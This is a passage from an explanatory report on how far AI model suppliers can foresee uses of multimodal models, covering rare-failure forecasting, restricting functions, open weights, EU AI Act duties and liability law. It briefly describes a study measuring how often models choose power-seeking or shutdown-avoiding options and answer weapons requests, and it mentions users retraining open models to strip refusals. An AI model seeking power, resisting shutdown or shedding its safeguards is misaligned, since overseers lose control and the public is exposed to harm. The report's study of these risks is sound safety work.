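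Twenty-one people familiar with AI tried the program and pointed out that it ignored considerations such as vulnerable groups and existing safeguards. In response, the researchers added 13 features. The program's choices beat those of a generic method in 86% of comparisons before the change and 91% after it. A language model judged these comparisons, and people checked only a sample of those from before the change. The figures are therefore weak evidence that developers would find the program's choices more useful.

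An incident can help only if someone reports it, and companies seldom do. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 incidents with companies' mandatory filings to the US financial regulator. The companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Half of the incidents involved a type of risk that the company's filings did not mention before the event or in the next report.

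The companies may have foreseen more than half of the incidents. The filings exist to inform investors, so a company may leave out a harm it knows about if it considers the harm too small to affect its finances. Risks to the company appeared far more often than risks to the public. The filings covered the risk type of 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. The public databases therefore depend mainly on journalists. The abusive husband's case would appear in one only if his wife found the phone, told someone and attracted press attention.

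### Forecasting rare failures from a small sample

A supplier that knows which failure it is worried about can forecast the risk by testing far fewer requests than the model will eventually receive. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measured how close the model came to failing on each test, not only whether it failed. A model can answer the same request differently each time, so a request it has just refused may still have, say, a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer.

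The method looks at the most dangerous requests in the sample. Let Q(n) be the failure probability that only one request in n reaches or exceeds. The researchers assume that for large n

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−c)

and estimate C and c from the ten most dangerous requests. If Q is written as 1 in 10ᵏ, this means that k shrinks by the same factor whenever the number of requests grows tenfold. In the invented example below, the factor is three-quarters.

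| Number of requests | k | Failure probability of the most dangerous request | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 1 in 178 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 1 in 49 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 1 in 18 | forecast |

No request the supplier has seen fails more than once in 1,000 attempts, but the supplier should expect a million requests to include one that fails about once in 18. Anyone who finds that request can repeat it until it fails.

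Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for help making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That share was 72% across all the sample sizes in their main comparison. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. This is a safety advantage because forecasts that are too low give false reassurance.

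They also imitated the variety of deployers by generating 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a deployer gives a model, for fields such as sales and medicine. They then forecast how likely the model would be to choose a bad option, such as gaining power or avoiding a shutdown, in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose to 0.14 in the cases that matter most to a supplier, where no prompt in the sample had made the bad option the more likely choice.

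These forecasts assume that future requests resemble the sample. That was true in the experiments because the researchers drew both from the same source. But real users change, and the researchers acknowledge that attackers adapt and that people take models into new settings. If the camera's supplier collects its sample from blind people's homes, the forecast may be accurate for a million more such homes but useless for a warehouse. The researchers suggest taking samples from past use or a small trial, and updating the forecast as new requests come in. They tested forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in requests, whereas a popular model can receive billions.

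The supplier also has to define the failure well enough for a program to recognise it. This is fairly easy with a recipe for chlorine gas but much harder with the abusive husband, because the model's answer, "She has just gone out", is correct and contains nothing forbidden.

### Narrowing the model instead of predicting its use

A supplier doesn't need to foresee the uses of a function it leaves out. It can also act on a danger it has been unable to measure. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

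Withholding a function is the most reliable way to narrow a model's uses. In March 2024 OpenAI described Voice Engine, which could copy a voice from a 15-second recording, but did not release it widely because of the risk of misuse. In an early trial, doctors had used a recording from a young patient's school project to recreate her voice after she lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. Other patients like her could not get the same help from OpenAI while it withheld Voice Engine.

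Limiting users to a fixed set of voices, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, is milder, but a user who wants to hear her own regional accent may not find it. Google later allowed a voice to be copied only with the speaker's verified consent, which restores some of that choice and requires the company to check the consent properly.

A supplier can also restrict the permitted uses in its terms. A precise rule burdens honest users little, but it stops only people who obey it. Some users broke xAI's rule against sexual images of real people, for example. Approving each deployer in advance is stricter, but it also excludes people who never apply.

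For the camera, each restriction would also affect someone with a good reason to use it.

| Restriction | Whom it hinders | Who else loses |
|---|---|---|
| The model speaks only when asked | husband, manager | the blind man, who can't see when there is something to ask about |
| Each session ends after an hour | husband, shopkeeper | the daughter, who is asleep when her father wanders off |
| The model never describes people | husband, manager, shopkeeper | the blind man, who wants to know who is at the door |
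| Only approved organisations get access | husband | the beekeeper |

Narrowing also makes testing easier. Removing speech output, for example, would cut the 105 input-output pairings counted earlier to 45. But the remaining pairings may include the most dangerous ones, since text messages would be enough for the husband's purpose.

### Where the supplier cannot see

Usage analysis and staged release depend on requests passing through the supplier's computers. People can run an open-weight model such as Gemma 4 on their own machines, so their requests may not reach the supplier. They can also train the model further to remove its refusals. The supplier can publish a safer version, but it can't recall the old one or make anyone switch.

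A supplier that plans to publish a model's weights can still release the model in stages. OpenAI published its early text model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, starting with the smallest. Between releases it looked for signs of misuse, for which it had to rely on research partners and public reports. A supplier could also offer a new model through its own service first and publish the weights later. This would give it some usage data, though probably not from people who want an open model so that nobody can watch them.

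People who adapt open models could help suppliers anticipate uses by documenting new risks, but they seldom do. Rao and colleagues examined the 64,116 model descriptions on Hugging Face that had a section on risks and found that 96% of those sections were exact duplicates of others. They suspect that many developers who adapt an existing model reuse its original text.

When developers reach a model through an interface, the supplier may receive every request but lack much of the context that the developer has. If a care company builds the daughter's app, the company may know that the father has dementia, that the family discussed the camera with him and that the care worker agreed to it. The supplier receives only pictures of a front door and an instruction. Some business customers also have agreements under which the supplier doesn't keep their data, so it can't study the data later. The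 developer sees only its own users, so it can't tell whether a hundred other companies are having the same trouble.

Some laws require companies to monitor AI systems after release, but this doesn't by itself combine what the supplier knows with what the deployer knows. A supplier could ask each deployer to report the purpose and setting of its product, without any data about individual users. The care company might be happy to report this. A start-up with a new idea might be less willing to describe it to a supplier that could build the same product.

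## What does the law expect a supplier to foresee?

The law seldom expects a supplier to foresee every use of a product. Under the European Union's AI Act, suppliers of high-risk systems will have to consider the uses they intend and the misuse they could reasonably expect. Suppliers of the most capable models must already look for large-scale dangers. When somebody sues over an injury, courts usually ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable. From 9 December 2026, new EU rules will make software suppliers liable for injuries from defective products even if the suppliers were careful.

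### Why product law starts from a purpose

A manufacturer needs a particular use in mind to test a product. An inspector can check a licence-plate reader's error rates because the inspector and the manufacturer both know what the reader is for. Product safety law therefore generally starts from the purpose the manufacturer sells the product for.

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, treats AI systems in the same way. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. The provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents are the evidence of that intent. The Act also defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so, strictly speaking, a supplier that can't state a purpose can't state how well the system performs.

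Reasonably foreseeable misuse is any use outside that purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". It doesn't have to be malicious. A care worker who points a translation app for tourists at a medicine label is misusing it in this sense, and the supplier could easily have predicted that. The mention of other systems could also cover combinations like the students' face-search glasses.

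White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) criticizes the definition of misuse for not explaining whose intention counts. The definition of intended purpose partly answers this by naming the provider. But a deployer that changes a system's purpose can become its provider, and then the deployer's intention counts.

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model by the range of tasks it can competently perform and the variety of products others can build on it, without mentioning a purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that this omission makes it harder to tell which risk class a general-purpose system belongs to.

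The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments added one. As a result, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the EU regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. ChatGPT is an AI system, and the GPT model inside it is a general-purpose model. OpenAI is the provider of both, so both sets of rules apply to it.

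### When a broad description counts as a high-risk purpose

The Act's heaviest duties for systems apply to high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. The provider of a high-risk system will have to assess the risks of both its intended purpose and its reasonably foreseeable misuse.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May, a supplier could not avoid these duties just by never mentioning a high-risk use. If the supplier presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promoted it.

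On this reading, vague marketing could cause problems for suppliers. A slogan like "Create anything from anything" excludes no uses, so a supplier using it would need to state clear limits in all its other materials. However, the guidelines won't bind courts even in their final form, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

MLex's *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* describes a harder, hypothetical case in which OpenAI prohibits customers from screening CVs with ChatGPT but makes an exception for a few valuable clients. It isn't clear whether all of ChatGPT would then be high-risk, or only the service those clients use.

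Relying on documents also has a weakness, because a supplier can narrow a system's legal purpose by rewriting its instructions without changing what the system can do. The new instructions won't affect the abusive husband with the hidden camera because, unlike a careful hospital, he won't read them.

### The rules in force in December 2026

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with the Digital Omnibus on AI. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies against treating the Omnibus as only a postponement, because much of the Act already applies. The table also includes the new liability rules, which are a separate law.

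| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, including inferring employees' emotions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of suppliers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those suppliers; the duty to tell people that a system is reading their emotions |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that make intimate images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
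| 9 December 2026 | Product Liability Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment, education and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products such as lifts, toys and medical devices |

Lawmakers delayed the high-risk duties because the technical standards and the national authorities weren't ready. They chose fixed dates, so a further delay in the standards won't postpone the duties again.

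The ban that began on 2 December contains the Act's most detailed test of what a supplier should foresee. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the ban covers systems made to produce such images. It also covers systems made for something else if both users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without significant technical changes and the supplier has no reasonable and adequate safeguards against it.

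The explanatory notes to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) give examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the chance of such images. The supplier must also respond to misuse that it observes or people report, including new ways around its safeguards.

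This test is demanding but practical. A supplier has to know what its image generator can easily produce and check that its safeguards work, but it doesn't have to imagine each user or motive. The ban covers only realistic images that show intimate parts or sexual activity, so it probably doesn't cover many of the bikini edits in the Grok scandal that preceded it.

### What the supplier of a model has to tell others

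The supplier of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It must also tell companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limits. An annex to the Act lists what this information should include, such as the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable uses, and the modalities and maximum size of its inputs and outputs.

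A company that builds a telephone service on such a model will therefore learn that the model accepts audio. The list doesn't require the supplier to explain everything the model might infer from a caller's voice, and it may be that nobody knows. These rules also don't require the company to tell the supplier what it is building.

Suppliers of some models have extra duties because those models could pose a systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely through the products built on them. It includes reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model might pose a systemic risk if it made hidden-camera surveillance easy for millions of people, but a single case, such as one husband's hidden camera, isn't a systemic risk.

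The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion parameters would reach this threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The supplier then has to test the model, including by red teaming. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

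Publishing the weights doesn't remove these extra duties. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), open models can be exempt from some documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk. The site also reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures. The Commission did not name the companies, and a request for information doesn't mean a company has broken the rules.

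### What the Code of Practice asks for

The EU published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to help suppliers show that they meet their duties. Independent experts wrote it, and signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed. The transparency and copyright chapters are for suppliers of general-purpose models, and the safety and security chapter is only for those whose models pose systemic risks.

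Under the safety chapter, a supplier starts by listing the systemic risks its model could create. It considers dangers to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and uses what it knows about similar models and past incidents. The list must always include four risks: loss of human control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each risk, the supplier then writes scenarios of how the harm might come about. The Code largely lets the supplier decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them.

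The Code treats the ability to process several modalities as a possible source of risk, along with the ability to use tools or control physical systems. Suppliers have to test for each risk in the modalities relevant to it. If a model can speak as well as write, for example, its supplier can't test for manipulation using only written messages. The Code also calls for open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour instead of checking a known list.

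This is close to testing for kinds of harm instead of uses, and it has the same limits. It should lead a supplier to consider a voice model that persuades thousands of lonely people to send money. The supplier is less likely to consider a bank that scores its telephone staff on their mood, unless the supplier decides that such scoring could threaten fundamental rights on a large scale.

A supplier also needs somebody to act on the scenarios. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that companies must assign responsibility for overseeing and managing each systemic risk, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is done well. They must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. A supplier can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but signing it doesn't create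 a legal presumption of compliance.

### When a deployer takes on the supplier's duties

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company other than the original provider becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on such a system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a company that buys a general office assistant and uses it to rank job applicants would meet the last condition.

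The original supplier then stops being the provider of that system, but it has to help the new provider. The Omnibus specified that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing where needed. These rules are part of the high-risk chapter, so they apply to uses such as recruitment from December 2027.

However, a supplier that has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one doesn't have to hand over the documentation or cooperate in this way. The draft guidelines also encourage suppliers to exclude high-risk uses clearly. A company that ignores the exclusion could therefore have all of the provider's duties and little help from the only organisation that can inspect the model.

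That may be fair to the supplier, since the company broke its terms, but it doesn't help the job applicants. The supplier must still provide the general information described above, which narrows the gap. The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model built into it to agree in writing on information and technical access.

The law treats changing a system's purpose separately from changing the model. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* notes that the Commission has set a threshold for when a company that modifies a model becomes its provider. As a guide, the threshold is a modification that uses a third as much computing power as the original training. A company could therefore become the provider of a high-risk system just by giving a model a new purpose, without modifying the model enough to become the model's provider.

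### An example: judging employees' emotions

Suppose a model company releases a general model that accepts audio and video. A software firm builds it into a coaching tool for call centres that uses operators' voices and webcam pictures to score how cheerful, bored or angry they are. A bank buys the tool for its own call centre.

| Step | Role under the AI Act | Does the emotion ban apply? |
|---|---|---|
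| The model company releases the model for general use | provider of a general-purpose model | not directly, because it doesn't offer the model for this purpose |
| The software firm sells the coaching tool | provider of an AI system | yes, because it sells the system for this purpose |
| The bank uses the tool on its operators | deployer | yes, because the use itself is illegal |

Since February 2025 the Act has prohibited selling or using AI systems to infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives almost the same example, a call centre that tracks its employees' emotions with webcams and voice recognition. The bank can't defend itself by saying that the software firm sold it the tool. Both could face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

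The model company's position is less clear. It could easily have foreseen this use, since an end-to-end model can retain the emotion in a voice. But the ban on selling such systems applies to those offered "for this specific purpose", and the company offered its model for almost any purpose. If the company also sells a general assistant, then under the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* it should prohibit banned uses in its terms and build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse where these are feasible and proportionate.

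A safeguard could also block a good use. If the company trained the model never to comment on how a speaker feels, a deaf employee who follows meetings through captions could not use it to learn whether a colleague is joking or angry. The exception for medical reasons might well permit that use.

Now suppose there is no coaching tool. A manager at the bank uploads recordings to a general assistant and asks which operators sound fed up. The use is just as illegal, but no software firm has designed or advertised a product for it. Only the bank knows that the recordings come from its own staff, so it bears the main responsibility.

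Small design changes can determine whether the bank's use of the tool is legal. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* explains that detecting a smile isn't emotion recognition, but concluding that the person is happy is. A tool could therefore count each operator's smiles and leave the manager to infer the operator's mood, which might feel much the same to the operator.

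Whether the ban applies also depends on the structure of the model. The Commission interprets the ban as covering emotions that a system infers from biometric data, such as a face or the sound of a voice, but not from text alone. The bank would therefore fall under the ban if it used an end-to-end model, which processes the voice directly, but probably not if it used a chain of models that judged the operator's mood from a transcript. Data protection and employment law could still prohibit the transcript version.

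Each call also contains a customer's voice. The ban protects people at work, so the bank may analyse customers' moods, for example to send angry callers to experienced staff. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* explains that the bank must tell customers about this analysis. From December 2027 this will also count as a high-risk use, and a bank that had adapted a general assistant for it could become the provider. The bank would have to ensure that the system analysed only the customer's mood, even though an angry customer and an upset operator may be talking at once.

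### Foreseeability in negligence

The AI Act mainly sets requirements for companies before and during use, and authorities enforce them. An injured person usually wants compensation, and in many countries the traditional way to seek it is to sue for negligence. In English law, the claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused reasonably foreseeable harm.

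The kind of harm usually has to be foreseeable, but the exact course of events doesn't. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a 1963 House of Lords case, workmen in Edinburgh had left an open manhole under a tent with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy took a lamp inside and knocked it into the hole, causing an explosion. He fell in and was badly burned. The explosion wasn't reasonably foreseeable, but a child burning himself on a lamp was, so his claim succeeded.

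A supplier can foresee that some users will translate medicine labels and that a mistake could lead to a wrong dose. Under the reasoning in *Hughes*, that would probably be enough for foreseeability, even though the supplier couldn't foresee that a particular care worker would photograph a particular label. The claimant would still have to prove that the supplier was careless, which is difficult if the model translates labels better than most people could and the supplier warned users to check doses.

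Whether harm counts as foreseeable depends heavily on how a court describes it. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship spilled furnace oil in Sydney harbour. Sparks from welding ignited the oil, and the fire damaged a wharf. The court accepted that the crew could have foreseen the oil fouling the wharf, but not the oil burning on water, so the wharf's owners lost. If the court had defined the harm as "damage to the wharf", the owners would have had a much better case.

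In *Jolley v Sutton* (2000), an abandoned boat fell on one of two boys who had jacked it up to repair it. The Court of Appeal thought that only a lesser accident was foreseeable, such as a child falling through rotten planks. The House of Lords took the broader view that the council should have expected children to meddle with the boat in some way and get hurt. A user who finds an odd new task for a multimodal model is rather like these boys. Nearly every accident of that kind is foreseeable if judges describe the risk as "people will rely on the model's descriptions and be injured", but fewer are if they describe it as "someone will use it to navigate a railway station".

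A supplier's own documents can become evidence. A warning that a model confuses left and right on medical scans helps users, but it also shows that the supplier knew about the danger. This could tempt a supplier to write less, but silence offers limited protection because courts ask what a reasonable supplier would have foreseen as well as what the supplier actually knew.

Claims against a supplier are harder to win when the misuse was deliberate. English courts are generally reluctant to hold one person responsible for what another deliberately does, even when it was foreseeable. The abusive husband's wife would have a clear case against him but a much weaker one against the model's supplier.

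### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU has had liability without fault for defective products since 1985. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. It was often unclear whether software counted as a product. The new Product Liability Directive settles this by including software and AI systems, whether people download them or use them over the internet. It doesn't cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

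The new rules apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Google's camera glasses were due the day after, so they would probably fall under the new rules if Google sold them in the EU. A model released in November would generally stay under the old rules, although a substantial change to it later could bring it under the new ones.

The Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. If a wrong dose injures the care worker's patient, he can claim from the maker of the app. If a defect in the model caused the mistake, he may also be able to claim from the model's supplier as the manufacturer of a component. The owner of the letter on the desk would probably get nothing under the Directive, because it does not cover a loss of privacy.

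Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence if the claimant presents a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. This matters for large AI models, since a patient could hardly inspect one to find out why it misread a label.

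Foreseeability still matters when a court decides whether a product is defective. The court considers the safety that people are entitled to expect, including when the product is used in reasonably foreseeable ways. These can include misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a tired worker's lapse of attention. The court also considers the effect of other products likely to be used alongside it, and of any ability the product has to learn or acquire new features after release.

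A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. Member states may remove this defence. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, so the defence doesn't cover a supplier that failed to run a test other experts would have known to run. If the supplier keeps control of the product, for example by supplying updates, it must also account for what experts learn after release. A supplier might still use the defence for a truly unexpected ability or failure, although the cases described earlier suggest that such surprises are less common than suppliers might think.

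### Intended use in US medical-device law

In the United States, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges this intention from outward evidence, such as the product's advertising, design and distribution. A company therefore can't avoid regulation just by denying an intention that its conduct makes obvious.

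But the FDA's rule limits how much a company's knowledge counts as evidence of its intent. If a device is already lawfully on the market, the agency won't conclude that the maker intends a new use only because the maker knows that doctors use the device that way. Doctors may prescribe devices for purposes the FDA hasn't approved, and the rule avoids making manufacturers responsible for every such decision.

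That limit doesn't directly cover a general chatbot that has never been a medical device, but the American and European approaches still clearly differ. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a foreseeable high-risk use may become an intended one if the supplier describes its system broadly. American regulators look for further evidence that the company meant the product for that use. A public invitation to upload X-rays, like the one for Grok, would be much stronger evidence than a log showing that some users had uploaded them. The American approach protects companies that study how people use their products, while the European one gives companies more reason to be clear about their products' limits.

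### Who should bear the responsibility?

One position is that the main duties should fall on suppliers, because only they can inspect the model. The supplier has the weights, the training data and the test results. It can fix a weakness once for thousands of deployers, while a care company with ten employees can't find out why the model misreads handwriting. Without duties on suppliers, each deployer would have to repeat the same tests with less information and less money.

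The main objection to placing duties on suppliers is that they don't know how their models will be used. In their 2023 paper *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models*, Hacker, Engel and Mauer criticised a draft of the AI Act that could have required suppliers to manage the risks of every possible high-risk use. They thought this was practically impossible and so expensive that it would favour the largest companies. A supplier responsible for every use may also restrict its model too much, for example by stopping it from describing people to a blind man. Supporters can reply that the duties should cover what suppliers can inspect, such as a model's abilities, known failures and safeguards.

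Hacker, Engel and Mauer preferred regulation to focus on specific high-risk applications and on those who deploy and use them. The bank knows that the voices belong to its employees, and the care company knows that its users give out medicine. Each can test the model thoroughly in its own setting and decide not to use it there. They also wanted basic duties for developers and an obligation to share information with deployers.

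This works well for the bank, but a deployer may not know about a failure that appears only with an unusual accent or a badly lit photograph. In many cases there is also no deployer to regulate. The Act's definition leaves out people who use AI in their private lives, such as the abusive husband, or someone who uploads an X-ray or works out where a stranger's holiday photograph was taken. Criminal and privacy law may still apply to them, but the supplier of the app is usually the only company able to add a safeguard.

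A third position is that whoever puts the product on the market should pay for the harm it causes, whether or not anyone could have foreseen it. The patient with the wrong dose is just as ill either way, and a supplier can spread the cost across millions of customers or insure against it. The rule also gives the supplier a reason to look for dangers nobody has thought of, because it would have to pay for the harm they cause. Under negligence, it has less to gain from looking beyond what a reasonable supplier would check.

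However, making a supplier pay for everything its customers do on purpose would be hard to justify. Insurers may struggle to price risks with little history, and a small developer might stop publishing useful open models. The new Directive avoids some of these problems by requiring a defect, but this again raises the question of what people were entitled to expect. It also offers little help with harms such as surveillance or unfair treatment at work. If the bank's operators suffer no medically recognised harm, they have no claim under the Directive, even if the bank scored their moods for months. They depend on the ban and on somebody discovering that the bank has broken it.
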